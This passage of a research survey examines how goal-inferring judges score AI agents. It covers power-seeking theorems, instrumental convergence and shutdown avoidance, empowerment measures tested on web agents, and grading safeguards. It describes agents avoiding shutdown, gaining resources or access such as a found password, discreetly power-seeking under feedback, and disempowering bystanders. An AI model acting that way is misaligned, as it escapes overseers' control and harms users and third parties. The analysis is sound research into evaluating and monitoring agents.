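The judge could assess whether a finished run looks purposeful by comparing how often a purposeful agent and an aimless one would end where the run did. It would use this comparison instead of checking which goals remain reachable, which it can no longer do once the run is over.

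Suppose purposeful agents always reach their goals, and their goals are evenly spread over the four end states. Then a quarter of them end at each one. An aimless agent makes every choice at random. Half the time it goes left and ends at A. The other half, it goes right and then picks one of three exits, so it ends at C one time in six overall.

| End state | Purposeful agent | Aimless agent | Ratio | Probability of purpose, from even odds |
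|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| C | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1.5 | 60% |

An aimless agent needs only one chance turn to reach A but two to reach C. Reaching C is therefore evidence of purpose and reaching A is evidence against it, even though both agents may have done exactly what they were told. The partition function corrects for a similar effect by discounting a high reward on a task that almost any run would do well on.

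If the hall has n exits instead of three, the ratio is 2n/(n + 1) for an end state on the right and 2/(n + 1) for A. With ten exits, the ratios are about 1.8 and 0.18. As the number of exits increases, the penalty for going left keeps growing, but the bonus for going right stays below a factor of 2.

More runs would make the agent that wants A look more purposeful. If an agent with a fixed goal ends at A three times in a row, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 2, because an aimless agent would do this only one time in eight. But three runs ending at C would give a ratio of 54, so the agent that goes right would still look far more purposeful.

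Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out a general version of this comparison. They ask whether a system's behaviour is better explained by a goal, which makes it an "agent", or by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, which makes it a "device". A falling stone is easier to predict as a device. A neural network that plays Go is easier to describe as wanting to win than as a long list of numbers, and a thermostat is about as simple either way. Their method starts from even odds and calculates

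P(agent | run) = P(run | agents) / (P(run | agents) + P(run | devices)).

In experiments by Orseau and colleagues, a triangle moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had one of the balloons as its goal. Each possible device reacted only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ different rules. The researchers averaged over every possible error rate for the agents rather than assuming that they were competent.

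The result depends on which alternatives the judge considers. On the two-branch map, an agent that always turns left out of habit would also reach A in all three runs. Those runs are evidence of purpose if the only alternative is an aimless agent, but not if the alternative is an agent with this habit.

Xu and Rivera (2024) applied a similar ratio to whole policies in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. Their ratio is the probability that optimizing for a random reward function produces a given policy, divided by the probability of getting that policy at random. To estimate this ratio, they generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions. They solved half of them for random rewards and assigned random policies to the rest, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

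The classifier's most useful clue was whether the policy ever made the agent stay where it was, followed by the number of exits from the states the agent visited. Policies rated as more goal-directed stayed put less and visited states with more exits. At least in these environments, keeping options open was a sign of a policy optimized for a goal.

### POWER and optimality probability

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved more generally that keeping options open tends to be best when we don't know the goal. The paper represents a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. On the two-branch map, the agent collects the reward of each state it passes through, then stays at its end state and collects that state's reward at every later step.

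Turner and colleagues define two quantities, both of which depend on how probable each reward function is. The optimality probability of an action is the probability that some optimal policy takes it. POWER measures how well an agent in a given state can do on average across reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ is the discount factor, V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward the agent cannot influence, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

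Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. From the room, the agent can only go to A, whose average reward is 1/2, so the room has a POWER of 1/2. From the hall, it can choose among three end states, and the best of them has an average reward of 3/4, so the hall has a POWER of 3/4. Both figures hold for any discount factor above 0 and below 1.

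The probability that going right is optimal depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0, only the next state matters, so the room and the hall are equally likely to be better and the probability is 50%. It rises to 67.5% at γ = 0.5. As γ approaches 1, the rewards for passing through the room or hall become negligible. Going right is then optimal if the best of the four end states is on the right, which has a probability of 75%.

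The POWER of a state equals the judge's score for moving there at q = 0.5 if the goal has a reward of 1, every other state has a reward of 0, and the four goals are equally likely. The room then has a POWER of 0.25 and the hall 0.75. At this value of q, the judge gets no evidence about the agent's goal from the move. As q rises, the judge treats the move as evidence of that goal, so both moves score higher than the POWER of the states they lead to.

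Independent rewards are a strong assumption, and Turner and colleagues prove a result that doesn't need it. Their result requires that the options after one action include a copy of the options after the other. This means that swapping some pairs of states turns every path available after the second action into a path available after the first. The map meets this condition because swapping the room with the hall and A with B turns the only path on the left into one of the paths on the right.

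Under this condition, the action with more options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions if the agent can't return to its starting point after taking the other action. It is also at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions if the agent can reach the states on each side only by taking the action that leads there. The map also meets these two requirements.

Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other. For example, suppose one of the map's seven states has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. Going right is better in the four cases where the reward is in the hall or at B, C or D, and going left is better in the two cases where it is in the room or at A. The two moves are equally good if the reward is at the starting point.

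This theorem doesn't establish how probable the rearrangements are, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice. It also covers only optimal agents in environments with finitely many states, although *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extended the results to many other ways of making decisions. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which seeking POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, which a few very large rewards can raise without changing which action is usually best.

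### When some goals are more likely

The advantage of going right disappears if the judge is given good evidence that the goal is probably A, such as data showing that 70% of users ask for A and 10% ask for each of the others.

| Judge's prior for A | q | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

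Going right still keeps three goals reachable, but together they are now less probable than A. The two moves score the same when the judge's prior for A is 50%. A move's score therefore rises with the total probability the judge assigns to the goals that remain reachable, and the number of goals matters only if their probabilities are about equal. The evidence of purpose also reverses. If 70% of purposeful agents want A, the ratio becomes 1.4 for a run that ends at A and 0.6 for one that ends at C.

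The number of goals also depends on how finely the judge divides them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) calls this a "demarcation problem", because behaviour directed at one goal is hard to distinguish from behaviour directed at a more detailed version of it. Suppose A is a row of nine chairs, and the judge treats sitting in each chair as a separate goal. The map is unchanged, but there are now twelve goals, nine of them on the left. If the judge considers them all equally likely, left scores 0.75 at q = 0.5 and right scores 0.25.

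*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses a similar example against Turner and colleagues. Their results imply that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because an agent that has shut down can reach only one state. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

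Thorstad concludes that Turner and colleagues face a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers could make them safe by offering it. If agents would instead treat all of Dreamland as about the same as shutdown, we can infer little about what they will do from the number of states. For a judge, the second possibility seems more realistic. A language model would presumably see that the nine chairs are almost the same goal, but this requires a view about which differences matter, which it can't get from counting states.

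### The dispute over random goals

Much of the philosophical debate about these results concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same means, such as survival or resources. To test it, philosophers ask what an agent would do if we knew almost nothing about its goals. The answer depends on how they assign probabilities to the goals it might have.

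In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires. He assumes that the expected strength of its desire is the same for every outcome, that the actual strength is as likely to be above that average as below it by any given amount, and that how much it wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants the others. He proves that, under these assumptions, the agent is as likely to prefer one plan to another as the reverse.

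This applies to complete plans, so it doesn't rule out a preference for going right. On the map, an agent can plan to go to A, B, C or D. It is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but three of the four start by going right. Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that leave it more choices later. In his example, an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. With ten prizes whose values to the agent are drawn independently from the same distribution, it would take the first only one time in ten.

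Gallow denies that this amounts to a preference for power or survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing could lead to many more choices, so an agent that has random desires and can commit to a plan is much more likely to play than not. In a case like this, a judge that counted the choices that might follow an action, without weighing their likelihood, would reward recklessness. Gallow adds that having more options isn't always useful, because choosing takes effort and other people may resent an agent that has more options than they do.

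In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow told critics of a draft that the assumption to challenge was his probability distribution over desires, but asked which distribution they would use instead. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to assume less about the distribution. His must treat all outcomes alike, must not rule out any combination of values, and must give zero probability to an agent that values every outcome equally. The values an agent gives different outcomes don't have to be independent.

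These assumptions are enough to make going right more likely on the two-branch map. If the agent has one favourite end state, it goes right with a probability of 75%. If it has three equal favourites, there is a one in four chance that A is not among them, in which case it certainly goes right. Otherwise it has no reason to prefer either direction, and if it then tosses a coin, its overall probability of going right is 62.5%. With two equal favourites, the probability is again 75%. Under Tarsney's assumptions, the probability therefore can't fall below 62.5%, provided the agent cares only about where it ends up.

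Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what such agents will do. We can adapt his proof to four outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any outcome it chooses, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table shows the agent's best chance of getting an outcome it likes.

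| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes three of the four outcomes | 100% | 83% |
| Likes one of the four outcomes | 33% | 50% |

An easily pleased agent wants protection against the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the good one. Neither branch keeps more options open in a sense that matters to both. A judge could not determine which branch was better without information about which kind of goal to expect. Tarsney thinks power predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of controlling nearly everything, since that would suit almost any goal.

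Thorstad objects to treating rearranged goals as likely. His example is a person who can either help an old woman across the street or rob her. Swapping the values this person places on the two outcomes gives a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options would produce many more arrangements that favour crime, without making crime any more likely. Thorstad argues the same about an AI system that has learned its values from reasonably good training.

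One reply is to consider only goals that training could have produced. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is still likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. This answers the complaint that all possible goals are equally likely in the theory, but it doesn't fully answer Thorstad, who would presumably ask whether training makes some of the goals consistent with its rewards far more likely than others.

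Tarsney leaves open whether real AI systems have anything like random goals, and his argument doesn't depend on it. The judge's scores don't either, because they depend on how probable the judge takes each goal to be. If a judge assigns equal probability to every goal on a list, it will favour going right even if every real user wants A. A language model was trained on many examples of what people ask for, so it probably assigns very unequal probabilities to different goals. It may therefore favour actions that suit common requests, whether or not they keep many options open.

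### Skilled but unwanted

A high score for keeping goals reachable may show that a move is a competent choice for an agent whose goal we don't know, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted the move. If a customer asks an agent to close an account and the agent suspends it instead, the agent can still close, reopen or transfer the account later, so the suspension suits many possible requests. A judge that had to guess the request might score the suspension highly, even though the customer asked for the account to be closed.

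Thorstad similarly notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that POWER is compatible with almost any purpose, including saving whales or drinking green tea. A judge that measures only how useful an action is across many goals leaves out the harm the action might do and whether the agent had permission.

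*Instrumental Choices*, a 2026 test of language-model agents, gives each agent an official procedure for its task and a shortcut that is useful in most versions of the task. The rules on using the shortcut vary. A program checks the final state of the environment and records separately whether the agent completed the task and whether its actions were of a kind associated with self-preservation or acquiring resources. Such actions were uncommon overall and unevenly spread across the tests. An agent could therefore get full marks for the task and still be recorded as having taken the shortcut.

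A single score can't show this distinction, so people who train agents on it may reward the wrong thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that feedback intended to discourage power-seeking could accidentally reward discreet power-seeking, because power-seeking often produces useful results. This could happen even if the judge is given the task. A judge that has to infer the task also can't tell whether the agent needed the extra options to do what the user asked.

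### Whether real judges have this preference

There seems to be no published test of whether language-model judges favour actions that keep many goals reachable when they have to infer the goal. Xu and Rivera's classifier is the closest measured example, but it compared optimized and random policies in small artificial environments. In their language-model experiment, the classifier used the model's internal activity, not a trajectory, to determine how the model had been trained.

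*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a language-model judge to detect instrumental convergence. The prompt defines the term, gives examples such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, and instructs the judge to score from 0 to 1 how clearly a response shows the behaviour. This measures whether a judge can find the behaviour when prompted to look for it, not whether it would reward the behaviour without such a prompt.

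Researchers could test this directly on something like the two-branch map by hiding the agent's command, varying the number of exits from the hall, and checking whether the judge's score for going right rises with the number of exits. They would also need to have the judge estimate the likelihood of each goal beforehand. Otherwise, they could mistake a bias toward common requests for a bias toward keeping options open.

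## What happens when agents are scored by how much they can reach

Empowerment is a score that measures how much an agent's actions determine where the agent ends up. In tests on language-model agents, it often rose with task success, but it was also high for agents that wandered off to other websites or produced varied error messages. These tests are the closest available measurements for judges that infer a goal, but they are only indirect evidence because empowerment doesn't use or infer one.

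### Influence over the future

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted to measure how well placed an agent is in a way that would work for any species or robot. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Players of the board game Othello also do better on average when they have more moves available. But counting actions is not enough, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results.

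Their solution uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Let A be a sequence of n actions, and S′ what the agent's sensors read afterwards. Empowerment is

E = max I(A; S′),

where I(A; S′) is the average of log₂[p(S′ | A) / p(S′)], and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If each action has its own predictable result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results.

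On the two-branch map, the hall therefore has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The room has 0 bits, because the agent ends at A whatever it does. If the hall's exits led to random end states, the hall would have 0 bits too, even though the agent could still reach three places. Mohamed and Rezende (2015) explain in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that an agent seeking empowerment moves towards states from which it can reach the most future states. Such an agent would go right on this map.

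POWER measures the average reward an agent could get, so it depends on how likely each goal is. When all goals are equally likely, it also favours the hall. But suppose 70% of users want A, 10% want each of the others, and only the goal has a reward. The room then has a POWER of 0.70 and the hall 0.30, while the empowerment of each is unchanged. Turner and colleagues argue that POWER matches intuition in some situations where empowerment does not.

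Empowerment also counts influence that isn't useful to the agent. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that it sees. Evolution guided by empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, even if neither helped the animal.

### Measuring what an agent actually does

The maximum in the formula describes what an agent could do, and it is hard to calculate in a large environment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the agent's action and a later state, given the current state, when the agent follows its usual policy. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) calls a similar quantity "action empowerment" and contrasts it with the influence of a whole skill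 on future states.

The two-branch map shows what effective empowerment rewards. The table assumes people command each of the four end states equally often. It scores each of the run's two moves, using the end state as the later state, and adds the scores.

| Agent | Reaches the commanded goal | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes where it is told | 100% | 2.00 bits |
| Goes to B when told A, C when told B, D when told C, and A when told D | 0% | 2.00 bits |
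| Chooses every move at random | 25% | 1.79 bits |
| Always goes right, then picks an exit at random | 25% | 1.58 bits |
| Always goes left | 25% | 0 bits |

The first two agents get the same score because their actions predict their end states equally well, even though the second never does what it is told. The last two are equally successful, but the one that goes right scores much higher because it has a choice of exits.

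### Why empowerment might track reward

Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, empowerment sets a floor under average reward:

√E ≤ (β / e) J.

Here E is total effective empowerment over time, J is the agent's expected reward averaged over many reward functions, and e is about 2.718. β measures how reliably the agent prefers better actions. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and at high values it nearly always takes the best action.

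The proof assumes that the agent's behaviour varies because its reward function varies, so its actions can give information about the distant future only through what they reveal about that function. It also assumes that the agent's probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with that action's expected reward. Such an agent's choices reveal its reward function only if some actions have noticeably higher expected reward than others. High empowerment therefore implies that the agent is earning reward through its choices.

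The theorem also requires that rewards are spread uniformly over states, that the agent can reach every state, and that the horizon is long enough. Its result is therefore an average over evenly spread goals and guarantees nothing about one user's goal. It also assumes that the agent is trying to get reward, which rules out the agent in the table that always goes somewhere else. A judge that infers goals needs a similar assumption about competence, and the behaviour alone doesn't justify the assumption in either case.

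Even when the assumptions hold, the lower bound on reward may be low. Rearranging the formula gives J ≥ (e / β)√E, so this bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable.

### How EELMA estimates empowerment

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) adapts the theorem to language-model agents and tests whether empowerment tracks their average reward. Its method, EELMA, must handle text that describes the same state in different ways. For example, "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" mean the same thing, but a program that counts exact strings would treat them as different states.

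EELMA works in four steps:

1. It takes an observation, the agent's next action, and an observation from a random number of steps later in the same run.
2. A pretrained text model turns each of these into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. EELMA trains networks to pick out the true later observation from others drawn from different runs. They do this once with the current observation alone, and once with the action as well.
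4. It subtracts the first matching score from the second and averages the difference over many steps.

The difference estimates how much knowing the action helps predict what happens later. Researchers call this kind of training "contrastive" because the networks learn by contrasting the true continuation with false ones. The agents have goals during the runs, but EELMA receives neither those goals nor any rewards.

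Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. They could calculate the true empowerment in both environments, and EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation with it of 0.80–0.94. Empowerment also rose and fell with reward when they changed the agents. For example, removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting cut the agent's empowerment on the grid from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

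### How well it tracked success

The more realistic tests used four of the WebArena websites and four models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. The three OpenAI models completed only 5–17% of the tasks on each site. The results may not apply to current agents, which are far more capable than these four models.

Song and colleagues compared empowerment with discounted reward, which gives less credit for successes that take more steps. The two correlated at 0.83–0.94 on GitLab, Reddit and the shop's admin site, but had no clear relationship on the shopping site. The researchers suggest that agents could already move around the shop easily and were held back by their reasoning about prices.

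Each site had only four models, so a strong correlation within one site is not much evidence. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, which could easily be due to chance. Five simpler measures, such as the number of different states the agent visited, did worse, with correlations between −0.38 and 0.16.

The relationship is also less clear for success rate alone, which ignores how many steps the agents took. Each cell shows the success rate followed by the empowerment.

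| Website | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11.1%, 0.42 bits | 14.4%, 0.51 bits | 12.2%, 0.38 bits |
| Reddit | 4.7%, 0.42 bits | 14.2%, 0.71 bits | 17.1%, 0.39 bits |
| Shop admin | 9.3%, 0.36 bits | 14.8%, 0.46 bits | 17.0%, 0.36 bits |
| Shopping | 15.5%, 0.50 bits | 12.8%, 0.69 bits | 15.0%, 0.55 bits |

GPT-4o had the highest empowerment of the three on every site, but the highest success rate only on GitLab. Many of the differences in success rate amount to only a few runs, so they don't establish that o3 was the better agent. Part of the correlation may come from speed, since GPT-4o's successes took fewer steps than o3's on three of the four sites.

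Song and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on tau-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service tests that Advani used. Empowerment had a 0.71 correlation with reward over six points, one for each model on each of the airline and retail task sets. The models' order by empowerment matched their order by reward on airline tasks but not on retail tasks. The agents had more success and more empowerment on airline tasks, so the pooled correlation must come mostly from the difference between the two task sets.

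### Reach without success

On the retail tasks, the agents succeeded only 3–7% of the time. The smaller models made many invalid tool calls, which returned various error messages. Because the error depended on the call, EELMA recorded a strong influence on what happened next, but none of it helped the customer.

On WebArena's copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B left the test site for external ones in 40% of its runs, most often for the real Reddit. It did poorly on the tasks, but its empowerment was comparable to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3, which Song and colleagues attribute to the variety of pages it visited. The agent did control where it went, so a more accurate estimate of empowerment would not fix this mismatch between empowerment and task performance.

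In the third case, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's admin site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. The benchmark gave no reward for logging in. Averaged by run, typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (EELMA's approximation of mutual information can be negative, although true mutual information can't.) The difference between valid and invalid details was clear for passwords, but for usernames it could have been due to chance.

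Song and colleagues see this as a useful way to monitor agents, because the score flagged an important action without anyone listing such actions beforehand. They propose using empowerment alongside task success, especially where no one has defined a reward. They also recommend explicit safety checks and warn that optimizing for empowerment could lead agents to game the measure or explore unsafely.

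The same results are a reason not to use empowerment as a grade. In the login test, the agent needed access to do its job. If it had stolen the password to an account it didn't need, the score would presumably have risen just as much. A person can therefore use a high score to decide which action to check, but not to judge whether the action was useful or permitted.

It is unclear how far this applies to judges that infer a goal. Such a judge might infer, as EELMA cannot, that no sensible request would produce a string of invalid tool calls. But it might also infer from Qwen's visits to the real Reddit that the user wanted to browse Reddit, and record a success.

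Song and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate the empowerment of states in the grid and the Tower of Hanoi. They gave it a definition of empowerment and a summary of the observed actions and next states, and its ratings were 10–25 times too high. But they asked for a score from 0 to 10, while the true values were fractions of a bit, so much of the error may come from the scale. They also told Gemini to rate influence, so the test doesn't show whether a judge would reward influence when asked to grade a run.

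### Raising a person's empowerment

Another proposal is to train an assistant to increase the user's empowerment instead of its own. The assistant tries to give the user's actions more influence over what happens next, so it doesn't need to infer what the user wants. For example, it might move an obstacle out of the way without knowing where the user is going.

Myers and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. The assistant's partner was a program trained to imitate human players. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

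| Kitchen | Raises partner's empowerment | Infers partner's reward | Earlier empowerment method | Acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three tests, none of which involved real people. In the Cramped Room, trying to infer the partner's reward worked worse than acting at random, so a poor guess about someone's goal can do more harm than no guess.

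Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. When the next piece of code is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the program. Their method therefore trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. It finds that point by taking the longest continuation that satisfies

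−log p(continuation | code so far) < η,

where p is a language model's estimate of the probability and η is a threshold. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a rough approximation of empowerment.

The test used 554 programming problems, with another language model playing the programmer. With an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B, the simulated programmer solved 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% with the best alternative. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would prefer the new assistant to an untrained version limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of the new assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other's. The new assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, so some of the preference may be for an assistant that interrupts less.

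Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would become a general power-seeking agent. Training it to empower the user avoids that incentive, but the assistant can still harm other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with movable boxes. In 27–56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random did. An assistant that inferred the user's goal did so in 49–96% of layouts.

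The difference was greatest when the assistant could freeze the bystander in place. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them. In a preliminary test, the assistant maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts where maximizing only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the other 48%. It also reduced the user's reward.

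Other researchers have proposed measures that cover many people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) combines people's long-term power in a way that penalizes inequality and risk. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also aims for a fair total across people and over time.

Giving people more options can also conflict with what they want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them for that reason.

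## Ways to let a judge that infers the goal record a failure

A judge that infers an agent's goal can record a failure if it settles on the goal before it learns how the run ended. It also needs to see enough of the run to notice mistakes and needs a separate way to object to actions nobody wanted. Researchers have built checks for each purpose, but they tested them on judges that knew the task, so it is uncertain how much the checks would help a judge that has to guess it.

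### Fixing the goal before grading

In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a two-pass evaluator to grade 1,451 runs by 15 models on simulated banking tasks. In the first pass, a language model writes a "task contract" listing the user's goal, the constraints, the required actions and the acceptable ways for the run to end. The contract stays fixed during the second pass, in which a model reads the run, marks each item of the contract as satisfied, partial, failed, omitted or not exposed, and cites the turns that support each mark. Ordinary code converts these marks into scores.

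Freezing the contract is useful only if the first pass can't fit it to the outcome. Guo and colleagues hide the agent's identity and its reward from the evaluator. They list what the second pass receives but not what the first does, so it's unclear whether the model that writes the contract can read the run. This may matter little for these tasks, because each has a written definition that fixes the goal, but it would matter a great deal without one. They also don't compare frozen contracts with unfrozen ones, so the paper doesn't show how much freezing adds.

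The separation is clearer in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026). When an agent delegates a subtask to another agent, it writes a weighted list of success criteria using only what it knows at that point. A separate call to the model later scores the run against that list, and a run that didn't complete the subtask gets zero. *GroundEval* (2026) instead drafts a contract from an observed run, and a person corrects the draft before any scoring. The draft could easily describe whatever the agent did, so this method relies on a reviewer who knows what the agent should have done.

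Some systems keep the judging rubric constant instead of fixing the goal of each run. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) selects one rubric and applies it unchanged to new runs, which makes the verdicts reproducible. But a constant rubric doesn't help if the judge applies it to the wrong goal.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements. The judge first receives only the task and a screenshot of the starting page, and describes what good behaviour would look like. It then reads the whole run and grades it with that description in view. The researchers tested this on about 1,300 runs by web and desktop agents. The table shows results for four of the models they used as judges.

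| Judge | Failed runs accepted: ordinary judge | Failed runs accepted: standard written first | Successful runs accepted: ordinary judge | Successful runs accepted: standard written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 35% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 13% | 86% | 85% |

Accuracy rose by 4–14 points in all 14 configurations tested. The improvement doesn't seem to come just from extra computation. On the web tasks, the judge caught 71% of failures when it wrote its standard first, compared with 47% when it reasoned step by step and 48% when the verdict was a vote among several such answers.

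The method uses more computation than an ordinary judge. When a judge using this method supervised a web agent as it worked, the total token count was 2.2 times what the agent used alone, compared with 1.5 times for an ordinary judge. The method also rejects a few more successful runs, though some of these rejections are arguably fair. For example, an agent asked to buy the cheapest product of some kind may buy the first search result without comparing prices and happen to be right. The benchmark's program accepts this run, but the stricter judge may not.

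In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) gave a judge criteria that a model had written along with each task, before the agent started. They then removed the criteria and had the judge grade the same runs again. Its verdict changed for 632 of 2,968 runs (21.3%). Of these, 144 went from success to failure, so the other 488 presumably went from failure to success, which would mean the criteria had made the judge stricter overall. Lù and Reddy describe the 144 as false positives that the criteria helped to catch, but the judge marked those runs as failures only after the criteria were removed. They didn't check the verdicts against human labels, so we can't tell whether the judge was more accurate with or without the criteria.

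All of these judges had a task to work from. Without one, a first pass that can't read the run can only guess the goal from what people usually ask for. Suppose 85% of users on the two-branch map want B and 5% want each of the other three goals. The first pass would name B, and a run that ended at C would count as a failure. This catches runs that should have reached B but didn't, but it also fails 15% of the runs of an agent that always does what it is told. If all four goals are equally common, it fails 75% of them.

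### Inferring the goal from the start of a run

A judge could instead infer the goal from only the beginning of a run, then check whether the end of the run achieves it. Andrade and colleagues suggest applying their first step to partial runs as future work.

Suppose again that the four goals on the two-branch map are equally likely and that an agent takes the correct branch for its goal with probability q = 0.75. The judge sees the first move and assigns a probability to each goal. The run's score is the probability the judge assigned to the state where the run ended.

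| First move | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two runs in the earlier examples therefore score

left, then A: 0.75 / (0.75 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.5

right, then C: 0.75 / (3 × 0.75 + 0.25) = 0.3.

This reverses the preference for keeping goals reachable, under which going right scored 0.9 and going left scored 0.5. The judge still assigns a probability of 0.9 that an agent that went right has kept its goal within reach, but it has to divide that 0.9 among three end states. Left-then-A scores higher for any q above 0.5.

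The check therefore rewards early commitment. An agent that always reached its commanded goal would average 0.35 if the commands were evenly spread, while one that ignored its commands and always went left would score 0.5 every time. The judge also can't detect a mistaken left turn, since an agent that wanted B but went left would end at A and still score 0.5.

Dividing each score by the average score of the end states still within reach would remove the bias, but both runs would then score 1, as would every other run on this map. The first move gives no evidence about which of B, C and D the agent wanted, so the end of the run cannot contradict any earlier evidence of the goal.

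The check becomes informative if the early part of the run contains better evidence of the goal. Suppose the hall has a window onto each of B, C and D. An agent whose goal is B, C or D looks through the window onto its goal 80% of the time and through each of the other two 10% of the time, while an agent whose goal is A picks a window at random. If an agent goes right and looks through B's window, the judge gives B a probability of 0.72 and C a probability of 0.09. A run that starts this way scores 0.72 if it ends at B and 0.09 if it ends at C, so the judge can record a failure.

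Even then, the agent may have looked at B only to rule it out. A low score can mean that the agent explored, or changed its plan for a good reason. In real applications, the first few actions, such as logging in or finding the right project, often suit many tasks, so a judge may have to read quite far before it learns much about the goal. Whoever runs the test should choose the cut-off in advance, because a judge that could choose it after reading the whole run might pick a point from which the ending looked intended.

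### Comparing each faulty run with a clean one

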